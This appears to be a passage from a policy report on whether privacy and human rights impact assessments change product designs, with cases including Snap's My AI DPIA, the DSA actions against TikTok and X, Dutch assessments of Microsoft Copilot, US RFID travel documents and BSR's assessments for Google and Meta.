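| 26 May | Fourth version |
| 6 October | The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November | Fifth version |
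| 21 May 2024 | The ICO decides that the fifth version complies and takes no enforcement action |

Snap updated its impact assessment before it opened the chatbot to everyone, as good procedure requires. But the four early versions all recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 and marked it as "accepted". If that rating was right, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch. Snap said that the rating was a clerical error, that meetings on 22 to 24 February had rated the risk as medium, and that the team had not noticed the mistake as it was copied from version to version. The ICO accepted this explanation, which a senior executive gave in a signed statement, but remarked that the error had gone uncorrected through four rounds of a process that Snap called rigorous.

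Teenagers made up about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in the UK between 1 March and 18 April, when only subscribers had access. A team that edits the last version of an assessment tends to read only the parts it is changing, so old ratings can go unchecked. To avoid this, a reviewer could rate the main risks before looking at the previous ratings.

The early versions of Snap's impact assessment for its chatbot did not keep pace with changes to the product. The first three relied on a notice that told new users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later moved that instruction to a support page, and no version explained why, although there was evidence that users were sharing sensitive information with the chatbot. The warning did not return to the notice until December.

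Snap at first declined an informal request for the DPIA because it was a "live document" that the company was still updating. On that reasoning, outsiders would never see an assessment that is continually updated. An organisation can avoid this by saving a dated copy at every launch for them to examine.

In its preliminary notice, the ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had a compliant DPIA. ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) put the number of UK users at several million. Seven weeks after the notice, Snap delivered the fifth version of its DPIA. In it, Snap traced the data step by step to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied advertisements, and considered whether people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. Snap also gave reasons for its ratings of seven risks, whereas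 the earlier versions had given unexplained single-word ratings. It listed the measures it had rejected and assessed the risks to teenagers separately.

Snap made some changes to the product. It reworded the notice, and in February 2024 it told the ICO that parents could now switch off My AI on a teenager's account. The threat of an order to stop probably did more to bring about these changes than the four rounds of updating.

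The decision covers only the DPIA as it stood in November, so it does not finally settle whether Snap had met its duty at launch, nearly nine months earlier. The ICO also checked whether Snap had assessed the right questions, but did not endorse its answers. For example, Snap concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with older services, and the ICO made no finding on whether that conclusion was reasonable.

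The ICO got involved earlier with a newer product, Meta's Muse agent. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) describes talks with Meta about the company's legal duties before the UK release. Meta also agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme while the product develops. Continued monitoring suits an agent better than a single document does, but the scheme is voluntary, and the statement does not specify what Meta will report or how often.

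### Duties to assess before a launch

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their systemic risks every year and before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also send the European Commission a report.

The second duty became an issue in April 2024, when TikTok released TikTok Lite in France and Spain. A rewards programme in the app gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* states that TikTok had provided no risk assessment report for the launch, so on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later.

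On 5 August the Commission legally bound TikTok to its commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. TikTok did not concede that it had broken the law, according to Silicon UK's *TikTok Withdraws Rewards Programme From EU After DSA Probe*.

The case took 105 days, less than half the time between the ICO's first formal demand to Snap and its final decision. This was probably partly because a missing report is easy to establish, while the ICO had to show in detail why an existing one was insufficient. The drawback of the speed was that the case ended without a public finding on whether the rewards were addictive. A company designing a similar programme learns that it must file a report first, but learns little about what a good report would conclude.

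The trigger is also open to interpretation. A platform has to judge for itself whether a new function is likely to have a "critical impact", and it has an interest in deciding that it is not. This issue has now arisen with the social network X and its built-in AI chatbot, Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to produce sexualised images, including of children.

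On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok. One question is whether X sent a specific report on Grok's functions before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk because X considered its controls adequate. The case was still open in early December 2026.

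Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a product out of an assessment by treating it as separate. The transit authority could make the same mistake by calling the agent a report-writing tool and leaving it out of the DPIA for the cameras.

Two other regulators are examining X's assessments under different laws. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February that covers X's duty to carry out a DPIA. In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to update their risk assessment before any significant change to the service, a broader trigger than "critical impact". According to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom narrowed the case in October to illegal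 content, including the duty to assess its risks, and had not yet issued provisional findings.

Ofcom has also applied the British rule to a more ordinary feature, Instagram Instants, which lets users share disappearing content. Fox (2026), in *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*, reports that the regulator is investigating whether Meta adequately assessed the feature's risks before launching it in May. In an earlier case, a warning from Ofcom led Snapchat to revise its whole risk assessment, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. Snapchat must now add safety measures to match the risks it has acknowledged.

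Annual assessments catch gradual changes that assessments tied to launches would miss, but an organisation can repeat them without acting on them. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still contest the finding. Each new version of the stations' assessment should therefore list the measures promised in the last one and whether they worked.

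### Checks at each stage of development

Another method is to spread the work over the life of the product and ask at each stage only what people can already answer.

| Stage | What the team can find out | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Whether extra guards or help buttons would do | Everything |
| Prototype | Which passengers the software flags in test footage | The behaviours it scores |
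| Pilot at one station | What guards do after an alert | Guards' rules, the alert threshold, the decision to buy |
| Launch | Whether the pilot's results hold at other stations | Which stations use it |
| Operation | Who complains, who stays away, what guards invent | Settings, access, and the contract when it comes up for renewal |

This suits the Collingridge dilemma because the easy changes come first. Snap, by contrast, held its risk meetings three to five days before launch, when a serious objection would have meant cancelling a release.

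With staged checks, each team can leave the hard question to the next. The prototype team assumes that the pilot will show whether guards are fair, the pilot team assumes that one calm station is typical, and by the launch the authority has paid for everything. It helps to write down the conditions for stopping before the pilot begins. For example, the authority could decide not to buy the software if guards detain even one innocent passenger during a pilot with 300 wrong flags. Passing the pilot would not prove that such detentions are rare, but the authority could no longer explain away a bad result.

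### A quick screen before a full assessment

Full assessments cannot keep up with frequent releases. Telia's human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) took about two months each, so assessing 40 updates a year would take 80 months of work. Members of the Global Network Initiative also asked when an HRIA makes sense and when ordinary due diligence is enough.

A quick screen, taking an hour or two, can identify which updates need a full human rights impact assessment (HRIA). Someone checks whether the update affects new people, gives the system new data or powers, or makes a severe harm possible. A change to the colour of an alert button needs no further assessment. An agent that can message the police needs a full HRIA, with interviews and outside experts, because a mistaken message could lead to someone's detention. The worst plausible outcome should determine the level of assessment, in line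 with the UN principle that the most severe harms come first. Most messages to the police may well be harmless, so an average would hide the harmful ones.

The screen will miss some cases. Suppose four of the 40 updates could cause severe harm and the screen has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing each of those four. The chance that at least one gets through in a year is then about 34%. The screener usually has only the vendor's release notes, which may describe a new ability to recognise people from their clothing as "improved tracking". To find out how often the screen fails, the authority could send a small random sample of cleared updates to a full assessment.

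A rapid screen also leaves no time to ask the people affected. Release notes will not describe how an update affects a homeless woman, for example, so the authority should keep a standing arrangement with a charity that can comment within days.

### Assessing by use and sector

AI agents can be used for tasks as different as booking a haircut and, in a swarm, probing government computer systems. Wisniak therefore argues for assessing them by specific use and sector, starting where harm is most severe and people are least able to push back. She singles out policing and immigration enforcement, especially where one highly autonomous system combines biometric matching, case management and predictions about whom to target.

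In the stations, the same agent might search for a lost umbrella and compile a file on a teenager for the police. Assessing each use separately would let the authority approve the first and refuse the second, whereas a single assessment of the agent would average their risks.

Domino and Weedon (2026) make a broader argument for this approach in *Who Is AI Risk For?* They argue that risk depends on context. They object that much of the debate treats it as a property of the model, which leaves it to laboratories and technical experts and pushes aside questions of rights and accountability. Their argument is persuasive for the file on the teenager, where the harm comes from who reads it. It applies less well to a fault in the model itself, such as misreading people with movement disorders, which would be present in every use.

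The method fails when uses are not kept separate. A guard using the agent to look for an umbrella, for example, can also ask it about the teenager. The authority can prevent this by limiting each agent's technical permissions to the uses its assessment covers, so that the lost-property agent cannot open alerts or write to the police. Any request for a new permission then triggers a reassessment. Staff cannot overlook this trigger because the agent will not work without the permission.

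### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

It makes sense for the provider of a general-purpose model to assess what is the same for every customer, such as error rates for different groups, and for each deployer to assess what is specific to its own setting. Otherwise, many deployers would repeat the same tests, often badly.

A system can still cause harm when the provider and the authority have each assessed their own part accurately, because neither assessment may cover how the parts work together. For example, the provider might show that its model refuses to name people from their faces, and the authority might check that the agent stores no names. The agent could still identify a passenger by matching the time of an alert with a travel card.

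Somebody has to be responsible for the whole system. In the Snap case, the ICO found that Snap alone was the controller, although OpenAI's model produced the replies and Microsoft supplied the advertisements. Snap therefore had to describe what data each company received and how long each company kept it. Under the AI Act, a deployer that repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to an authority that bought a general office assistant and then used it to judge passengers' behaviour.

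The division works only if the vendor and the authority keep sharing information after the sale. The vendor should tell the authority which uses it has tested, which failures it knows about and what it is about to change. The authority should report incidents back, because the vendor may otherwise treat a problem with one customer's passengers as an isolated case.

### AI that carries out the assessment

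A company whose products change faster than people can review them may hand the reviews to an AI system. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until shortly before that, people had done nearly all the reviews of new features on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, considering issues such as privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading content.

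The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* adds that the system would work from questionnaires that product teams fill in. Meta replied that it would automate only low-risk decisions, keep people on complex cases and maintain a separate process for the EU. This is a quick screen on a very large scale. Its weak point is the questionnaire, because a product team will not describe a risk it does not see, and the system cannot visit the guards' room to find it. If the transit authority's manager called the agent an upgrade to existing cameras, an automated reviewer would probably class it as low risk.

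A former Meta executive told reporters that the company's move to automated risk assessments would create higher risks, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025). EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that are partly social, because reviewers need expertise from several disciplines. It adds that Meta tightened its rules on chatbots' sexual conversations with minors only after news reports. That example counts against Meta's judgement but does not show that automated reviews are worse, because people were probably still doing most of the reviews when Meta released those chatbots.

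The evidence on quality is limited. The *Privy* study supports using AI to prompt people who lack privacy training. It does not test an AI system that approves a product by itself, which is harder because nobody is expected to notice what the prompt left out.

A company could measure the risk without waiting for researchers. Suppose it automates 900 of 1,000 reviews, then has people redo a random 100 of the 900 without seeing the automated results. If they find no mistakes, the system could still plausibly have got up to about 25 of the 900 wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on which reviews those are, so the company should also have people redo every automated review of a feature that later draws serious complaints.

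An AI system would be most useful to the transit authority for monitoring the triggers for reassessment. It could compare each release with the last version the authority assessed, list new data fields and permissions, and check whether promised safeguards are still in the settings. In Snap's case, routinely comparing the DPIA with the live notice would have shown that the warning to users was gone. A person can verify that result in a minute, but rating how badly the homeless woman needs her shelter requires facts that aren't in any release note.

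## Do privacy assessments change designs?

A transit authority could follow every step described so far and still launch the software it first ordered. An assessment has changed a design only if the system that launches differs from the one that would have launched without the assessment. If the station software launches without the pacing score, the authority's DPIA caused the removal only if the vendor would otherwise have kept the score.

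Researchers can't observe the same project both with and without an assessment, so they have to infer one of the outcomes. They may give the assessment too much credit if staff list safeguards that engineers had already planned, or if a newspaper's criticism of the feature that month prompted the change. They may give it too little credit because a developer who expects awkward questions about a feature such as pacing may leave it out before anyone starts the form, and a project that a manager drops at the idea stage seldom leaves a report.

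Dated copies of the design from before and after the assessment would be better evidence than a manager's memory, especially with minutes that explain each change. An experiment would be better still. A large public body could draw lots to decide which 20 of 40 projects its assessors examine at the idea stage and which 20 just before launch. All 40 would have a DPIA before processing starts, as the GDPR requires. If 12 of the early projects and six of the late ones then changed their design, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 59. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 350 projects, and the experiment would measure only the effect of assessing early rather than late.

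### What the research covers

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on PIAs in practice. A search of four databases in November 2023 found 746 records, and the review included 45 studies. Thirty of these collected new data, none through a controlled trial. Twenty-eight used qualitative methods such as interviews and case studies, and four used surveys, including two that used both.

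The 45 studies vary in quality. By the reviewers' checklist, only 10 of the 28 qualitative studies adequately described how they collected their data. Eleven of the 45 are chapters of one 2012 book, and several describe the writer's own experience with PIAs at companies such as Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone. People who run a company's PIAs know details that outsiders do not, but they have a reason to present the work as useful.

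The studies most often report legal compliance as a benefit, including easier dealings with regulators. Several also report that a PIA helped developers find threats, choose safeguards and justify the data they collected. These uses are closer to changing the design, although a developer can justify a data field and then keep it.

The failings are more specific, and each explains how a team can complete a PIA without affecting the system.

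| Failing | Why the design stays the same |
|---|---|
| The PIA comes late | The organisation has already fixed the main features and spent most of the money |
| Staff do it as a formality | They finish the report and put it on a shelf |
| Nobody follows up | The people who would have to build the safeguards never hear of them |
| The client dislikes the findings | The final wording hides the main problems from potential critics |
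| The assessor depends on the client | A consultant who annoys the client may lose work |

The review cannot show how often these problems occur, because it counts how many studies mention a problem, not how many PIAs have it. Iwaya and colleagues also found that the studies contradict each other on whether PIA methods work at all. Checking afterwards whether organisations carried out the measures they promised would be one remedy, but a Dutch field study in the review found that organisations did little or no auditing of their PIAs.

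In the 2025 interviews by Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, privacy professionals again put compliance first among the benefits. Two of the three interviewers also worked on the review, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated teams. Interviews also record what professionals value in an assessment, which may differ from what engineers did after reading it.

### Two agencies and the same technology

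Comparing similar projects is a practical substitute for an experiment. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two US departments that planned to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which can be read wirelessly, into travel documents. The State Department chose them for passports. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose them for the form that foreign visitors carry, so that devices at land borders could record when a visitor left.

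| | State Department: passports | Homeland Security: visitors' forms |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the chip | The printed details and a digital photo | A number that linked to a database |
| Published PIA | One and a half pages, with no mention of RFID, risks or alternatives | 48 pages, with charts of threats and safeguards |
| Senior person responsible for privacy | An assistant secretary with other duties | A chief privacy officer who reported to the Secretary |
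| Outside scrutiny | Public criticism of the proposed rule | Meetings with privacy and immigration groups, and a committee of outside experts |
| Result | Stronger protection, a year late | Tests at five border crossings, then cancellation |

The State Department first rejected encryption, arguing that the chip held only what anyone could read on the passport's data page. This ignored skimming, in which a stranger reads the chip without the owner's knowledge and learns, at the least, that an American is nearby. Officials had discussed skimming internally in January 2003, but the department did not order tests of the chip's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after finishing the privacy impact assessment.

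Amid public criticism, the department then added shielding material to the cover, a code that stopped unauthorised readers from accessing the chip, and encryption. These measures changed the design, but the privacy impact assessment cannot have caused them because it did not identify the problem. By then the department was choosing among ways to protect an RFID chip, and it never examined whether a passport needed one.

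Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the chief privacy officer at DHS, hired lawyers and technologists and placed privacy officers inside individual programmes, including the one for border records. She also kept the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. Government guidance at the time let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held data only on foreigners, so DHS did more than it had to. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the better PIA to her independence, her expert staff and the outside committee.

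Two problems weaken the comparison. The article's introduction gives 48 pages, but its main text describes two PIAs of eight and 33 pages, 41 in total. Both date from 2004, whereas the PIA that dealt with the RFID test came out in July 2005, according to Congress's auditor, GAO, so the page counts do not compare two assessments of the same step.

DHS was also a poor model overall. In the 2006 figures that Bamberger and Mulligan cite, 76% of its systems that needed a PIA lacked a compliant one, compared with 16% across the government. Even the programme they praise began badly, with a senator complaining in December 2003 that DHS had not done the required PIA for its biometric technology. The two scholars were also not neutral observers of the passport project, since one of them was still waiting for the State Department's test results under a records request. Their account of the two departments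 may still be right, but with only one good case and one bad one, the difference could come from the people involved, the political pressure or the programmes themselves.

### Why Homeland Security dropped the chips

DHS ended the land-border tests in November 2006. Hite and Stana (2007), in *Homeland Security*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that the readers had failed to detect most travellers' chips. The chips also did not use fingerprints or other biometrics, so a record of a form leaving the country did not prove that its owner had left. In February 2007, Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave poor performance as the reason for ending the tests: "The RFID test proved, as GAO indicated, unsuccessful" (quoted in American City & County's *US-VISIT abandons use of RFID tags to track foreign visitors*).

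Bamberger and Mulligan accept this as the official reason but believe that the PIA process, together with scrutiny from the expert committee, Congress and the public, greatly helped expose the programme's weaknesses. Their claim is hard to support. Without a PIA, the readers would still have missed most of the chips, a visitor could still have given the form to somebody else, and GAO would still have been auditing the programme. The July 2005 PIA gave no reason to stop, because it concluded that safeguards would avoid or reduce the privacy risks.

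The evidence of influence on the choice of technology is better. GAO reports that the programme office compared 12 ways of recording departures and rejected satellite positioning, among other options, because a device that transmits signals could help someone follow the person carrying it. The office chose chips that did not transmit constantly and held only a number. DHS also planned to structure the number so that a stranger with a reader could not tell that it belonged to a foreign visitor.

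The programme's final study of alternatives is dated January 2005, about six months before the PIA on the test. That PIA therefore cannot have caused the choice, although the privacy officers and the earlier PIAs may have. Attribution is often difficult for this reason, because privacy staff who work with the engineers from the beginning can have their greatest effect before they write anything down, and the PIA then describes a decision already made.

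Court enforcement and central supervision might also help, judging by the history of the environmental law that inspired the PIA. Bamberger and Mulligan recount that many US agencies resisted environmental impact statements until courts began to stop projects for non-compliance and a White House council started to supervise the work. As of 2008, no court had heard a challenge to a PIA.

According to GAO's *DHS Privacy Office* (2007), major computer projects at the US Department of Homeland Security had to state whether they had a privacy impact assessment (PIA) when they applied for funds, and the threat of losing the money encouraged units to do one. Units with their own privacy officers also published more PIAs. Only three of the 11 units that had published any had such an officer, but those three accounted for 57% of the total.

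GAO also found that later PIAs explained design decisions better than the earliest ones, which contained almost no analysis of those decisions. But GAO reviewed the documents and did not compare the systems. The workload made careful analysis harder. DHS published 25 PIAs in 2006 and expected 188 systems to need one in 2007, and each took about six months to write and approve.

### Dutch assessments of Microsoft and Google

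An assessment by a large customer can leave clearer evidence of its effect on design, because the supplier has to respond, often in writing. In the Netherlands, SLM Rijk, a unit in the Ministry of Justice and Security, negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon on behalf of the central government. It commissions data protection impact assessments of their products and uses the findings in the negotiations.

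Privacy-Web's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* describes an early round of talks, in April and May 2019, in which the Dutch government and Microsoft removed or adequately reduced the remaining risks in Microsoft's office software. They wrote the result into the government's central contract with Microsoft, so it applied automatically to every public body that bought under that contract, including small agencies with no privacy lawyer. The government later assessed Google's office software, and in 2021 Google agreed to new privacy terms for Dutch government and education customers.

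The most recent round concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that summarises documents, drafts text and can search an organisation's internal files and emails. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, also took part.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The DPIA finds four high risks, and SLM Rijk advises against using Copilot |
| 4 April 2025 | Deadline that Microsoft sets itself for a list of commitments |
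| September 2025 | An update for SURF rates two of the four risks medium and the other two low |
| May 2026 | A new assessment leaves the same two risks at medium |

In its memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), SLM Rijk told public bodies that they could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law and announced talks with Microsoft. One high risk was that Microsoft kept certain usage records for an unknown period, which could let someone re-identify the users. Another was that Copilot could produce false information about a person, which might harm them at work or elsewhere. Privacy-Web's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* reports that Amsterdam decided not to start a pilot, which changed more for the city's employees than any new setting would have.

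Microsoft answered in a letter, which Belghmidi published on the company's website in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. It promised to store personal data in diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal purposes. It also made softer commitments to describe its data categories more clearly, provide a guide for people who request their data, and discuss how customers could check the accuracy of Copilot's statements about people.

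The storage limit is good evidence that a DPIA changed a product. The DPIA identified the unknown storage period as a risk, Microsoft replied to the unit that had commissioned the assessment, and the limit followed. Microsoft describes the limit as a general policy for its 365 apps and services, so customers elsewhere may benefit without having paid for the assessment.

The consultants who did the assessments still considered 18 months excessive. This and inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers are the two risks they still rated medium in Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). Microsoft had announced improvements to the interface but had not yet introduced them by September 2025, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*.

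SURF planned another review after six months and warned that the medium risks could become high if Microsoft did too little. On 27 May 2026 Kimmijser, Microsoft's public sector lead in the Netherlands, reported in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the advice to Dutch organisations had not changed and that the two medium risks remained. The storage limit was still 18 months. Microsoft has an interest in presenting the outcome as approval, but reporting the unchanged limit does not serve that interest. Microsoft appears to have made its main change while the advice was against buying Copilot, and it had less reason to go further once public bodies could use it.

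An assessment could easily get credit for a design change that had another cause. Between the first DPIA on Copilot and its update, Microsoft added a filter meant to stop Copilot from judging employees on the basis of their workplace messages. Kimmijser says that Microsoft introduced it in dialogue with works councils, which represent employees, but a reader comparing the first DPIA with the update could take it for a result of the DPIA. Privacy Company treats the filter partly as a problem, because customers could not adjust it or switch it off and had too little information about what it removed.

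The letter also contains a hint of bargaining over the assessment itself. Microsoft wrote that, in consideration of its commitments, it understood that SLM Rijk would amend the DPIA to show that the concerns had been addressed. A supplier can reasonably expect an assessor to record an improvement, but the buyer also wants the product, so both sides gain from a lower risk rating. The two medium ratings suggest that the assessors did not simply accept Microsoft's view.

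The other ratings fell partly because of measures that universities and schools must take, rather than Microsoft. The ratings are low only if each institution takes the recommended steps, such as writing a policy on generative AI, blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine and monitoring the quality of its output. If a school with one IT manager switches on Copilot without taking these steps, its pupils and staff face a higher risk than the published rating suggests. SURF asked institutions to share complaints about inaccurate personal data, which could reveal some failures, but only where people notice and report the errors.

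### Germany's Corona-Warn-App

The Corona-Warn-App, which Germany introduced in June 2020, warned people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Its most important privacy feature was that phones stored and compared the contact records themselves, so the government had no central list of who had met whom. The government had originally supported central storage but dropped the idea in April 2020.

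The official DPIA came out with the app, about seven weeks after the government dropped central storage, so it recorded that decision rather than causing it. Earlier in April, before the decision, researchers and digital rights groups had campaigned against central storage, and a German association of computer professionals had published its own DPIA of contact-tracing apps. Apple's limits on how apps could use Bluetooth also made the central version hard to build. The association's DPIA came early enough to influence the decision, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the campaign or Apple's limits.

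The official document was useful in a different way. Because it was public, critics could point out omissions, as the 2025 analysis did with its narrow treatment of people's rights. Such criticism can improve a later version of the app, but once millions of people had installed it, revisiting the choice between central storage and storage on phones would have cost too much.

### What the successes share

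These cases are a selective sample, since companies that quietly ignore their DPIAs are rarely written about. Features that the successes share may also be common among failures. With that caution, the cases can be compared on the four conditions that seem most likely to matter.

| Case | Power to refuse | Early timing | Independent experts | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US passports | Weak | No | No | Strong |
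| US border chips | Some, through the Secretary's support | Partly | Yes | Some |
| Microsoft Copilot | Strong, as a large buyer | Before most public bodies used it, but after its release | Yes | Strong |
| Corona-Warn-App | Weak for critics | Yes for the outside DPIA, no for the official one | Yes, outside the government | Strong |

Publicity appears in every row. The passport case shows that publicity can change a design even when the official PIA is nearly worthless. A good PIA still helps critics, because it names risks they can argue about without first learning how the system works. The State Department's PIA did not mention the chip, so the department's critics would have needed to study a large set of technical standards.

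Suppliers seem to respond most to someone who has the power to refuse. Microsoft responded within months to a DPIA whose findings were an obstacle to its business with Dutch public customers. Snap responded similarly to the threat of an order, and TikTok withdrew its rewards programme after the European Commission threatened to suspend it. South Wales Police changed its rules after losing in court. In each case, someone outside the project could withhold something it needed. Internal privacy staff rarely have such power, although DHS came close when it tied PIAs to funding.

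The timing of an assessment affects what kind of change is still possible. DHS could reject satellite positioning because it had not yet built anything. The State Department, which had already settled on the chip, could only shield and encrypt it. Microsoft had already released Copilot, so the Dutch talks produced a storage limit and clearer documents but did not change how the assistant works.

Expert staff make an assessment more likely to find the right problem, but the DHS case shows that this expertise can depend on one person. Kelly left in September 2005, and her permanent successor, who took over the following July, had little experience of privacy policy and weaker ties with the profession. Bamberger and Mulligan recommend a rule that protects the post, such as a right to report directly to legislators, which would outlast any one officer. They also recognise that privacy officers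 who work inside project teams hear about problems earlier but may find it harder to oppose their colleagues.

The transit authority has little power over its vendor if it acts alone. If 20 authorities commissioned one DPIA of the software, published it and agreed not to buy until the vendor removed pacing from the score, the vendor would have to weigh the cost of the change against losing 20 contracts. They could follow the Dutch example and put the change into a shared contract that also covers later buyers. Each authority would still have to assess its own stations, because guards could still move the homeless woman on even if the product were corrected. The group should also be able to withhold later payments, since the vendor would probably be less willing to make further changes once all 20 had signed.

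## Do human rights assessments change designs?

HRIAs leave less evidence than privacy assessments, because no regulator reviews them and companies do not have to reply to them. Outsiders learn about them from replies that companies chose to publish, from leaks and, for public bodies, from records requests. Six cases contain enough detail to compare an assessment with what happened next. Four of these involve companies, and the consultancy BSR did the assessment in each.

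| Case | Main choice | Assessment | Before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's celebrity recognition tool | Launch on 30 October 2019 | During development, with a summary in October 2019 | Before launch, but after Google had decided to build it |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Facebook was in wide use years before the violence of 2017 | May to September 2018 | After |
| Meta's encryption of private messages | Announced in March 2019 | October 2019 to early 2022 | After the decision, before the rollout |
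| Google's cloud contract with Israel | Won in spring 2021 | By early 2021 | Before signing, but after Israel had set the terms |
| Dutch pilots of a rights assessment for algorithms | Almost all the algorithms already existed | 2023 | Mostly after |
| Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check | Design began in 2019 | Before a live pilot in 2023 | After the city had decided to build it, before it affected applicants |

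### Limits built into Google's tool

The technique behind Google's celebrity recognition tool could find anyone whose photograph a customer loaded into it. Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee explain in *Google's Human Rights by Design* that Google commissioned a human rights assessment while it was developing the tool.

BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) lists its recommendations alongside what Google intended to do. *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019), published later the same month, describes what Google launched.

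| BSR's advice | What Google launched |
|---|---|
| Include only people who deliberately sought a public role | A fixed list of actors and athletes who make their living by appearing on television or in films |
| Let celebrities opt out | A form for requesting it |
| Approve each customer before selling | A manual review of every customer and its intended use |
| Limit the footage customers may search | Professionally produced video only, such as films and sports broadcasts |
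| Hold regular talks with customers about misuse, and train them | Not mentioned in the launch announcement |

BSR's human rights impact assessment (HRIA) for Google is the best evidence that an HRIA changed a product, since four of its recommendations match features at launch. Barnes and Schwartz, who managed the product, credit BSR with an essential role in shaping it. But Google paid for the assessment, and neither Google nor BSR has published a dated design from before BSR started, so Google might have planned some of these features anyway.

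Google does not let customers add anyone to the list, even for private use, which stops a broadcaster from loading photographs of protesters. The advice in BSR's published summary does not include this important limit, so it is unclear whether Google's engineers thought of it themselves or BSR suggested it in the full report, which Google did not publish.

The assessment also did not cover the tool's accuracy, which Google reviewed separately. BSR warned that a tool like this may recognise people of some races better than others, but it did not examine the data that would show whether Google's did. It added that if Google turned a customer away, a competitor with fewer controls might serve them instead.

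The vendor of the station software could copy the fixed list. If buyers could not add behaviours for the software to score, a station manager could not set it to flag everyone who sits down for more than ten minutes.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had spread widely on Facebook. The following year the company commissioned BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which appeared in full that November. Facebook (2018) accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

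The service had already launched by then, so BSR's recommendations mostly concerned how Facebook ran it. They included better enforcement of its content rules and a separate human rights policy. Facebook adopted such a policy in 2021 and later cited it as the reason for publishing another assessment in full, but the policy does not change how the platform ranks or spreads posts.

Other steps had a more obvious cause than the HRIA. In August 2018, while BSR was still working on the assessment, a UN fact-finding mission released its preliminary report, and Facebook banned Myanmar's army chief and other people and organisations. It also preserved data that it later began giving to UN investigators. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls the bans belated and asks whether the assessment was too little, too late. The criticism is fair with regard to the Rohingya,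 because an HRIA in 2018 could not protect people who had fled in 2017. The assessment could still help the next group at risk if Facebook acted on it. Allison-Hope, in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, writes that carrying out the recommendations is "far more important than the HRIA itself".

### Meta's 45 replies on encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot search it for abuse. In March 2019 Facebook, now Meta, announced that it would encrypt messages on Messenger and Instagram this way by default. That October it commissioned BSR to assess the plan's effects on human rights, according to BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of Meta’s Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* (2022).

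BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2022) of Meta's encryption plan considers how serious each harm is and how closely Meta is connected to it. BSR found that encryption would protect privacy, free expression and the physical safety of vulnerable people, but would make child abuse, trafficking and incitement harder to detect. It concluded that the plan would not in itself cause or contribute to harm as long as Meta took reasonable precautions. Because BSR supported the plan, the case does not show whether Meta would have dropped it on BSR's advice.

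Meta (2022) answered every recommendation separately, which few companies have done in public.

| Meta's reply | Number | Example of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | 34 | Make it easier for users to report abuse |
| Implementing in part | 4 | Have reliable outside organisations audit the software that moderates content |
| Assessing feasibility | 6 | Build human rights checks into privacy reviews |
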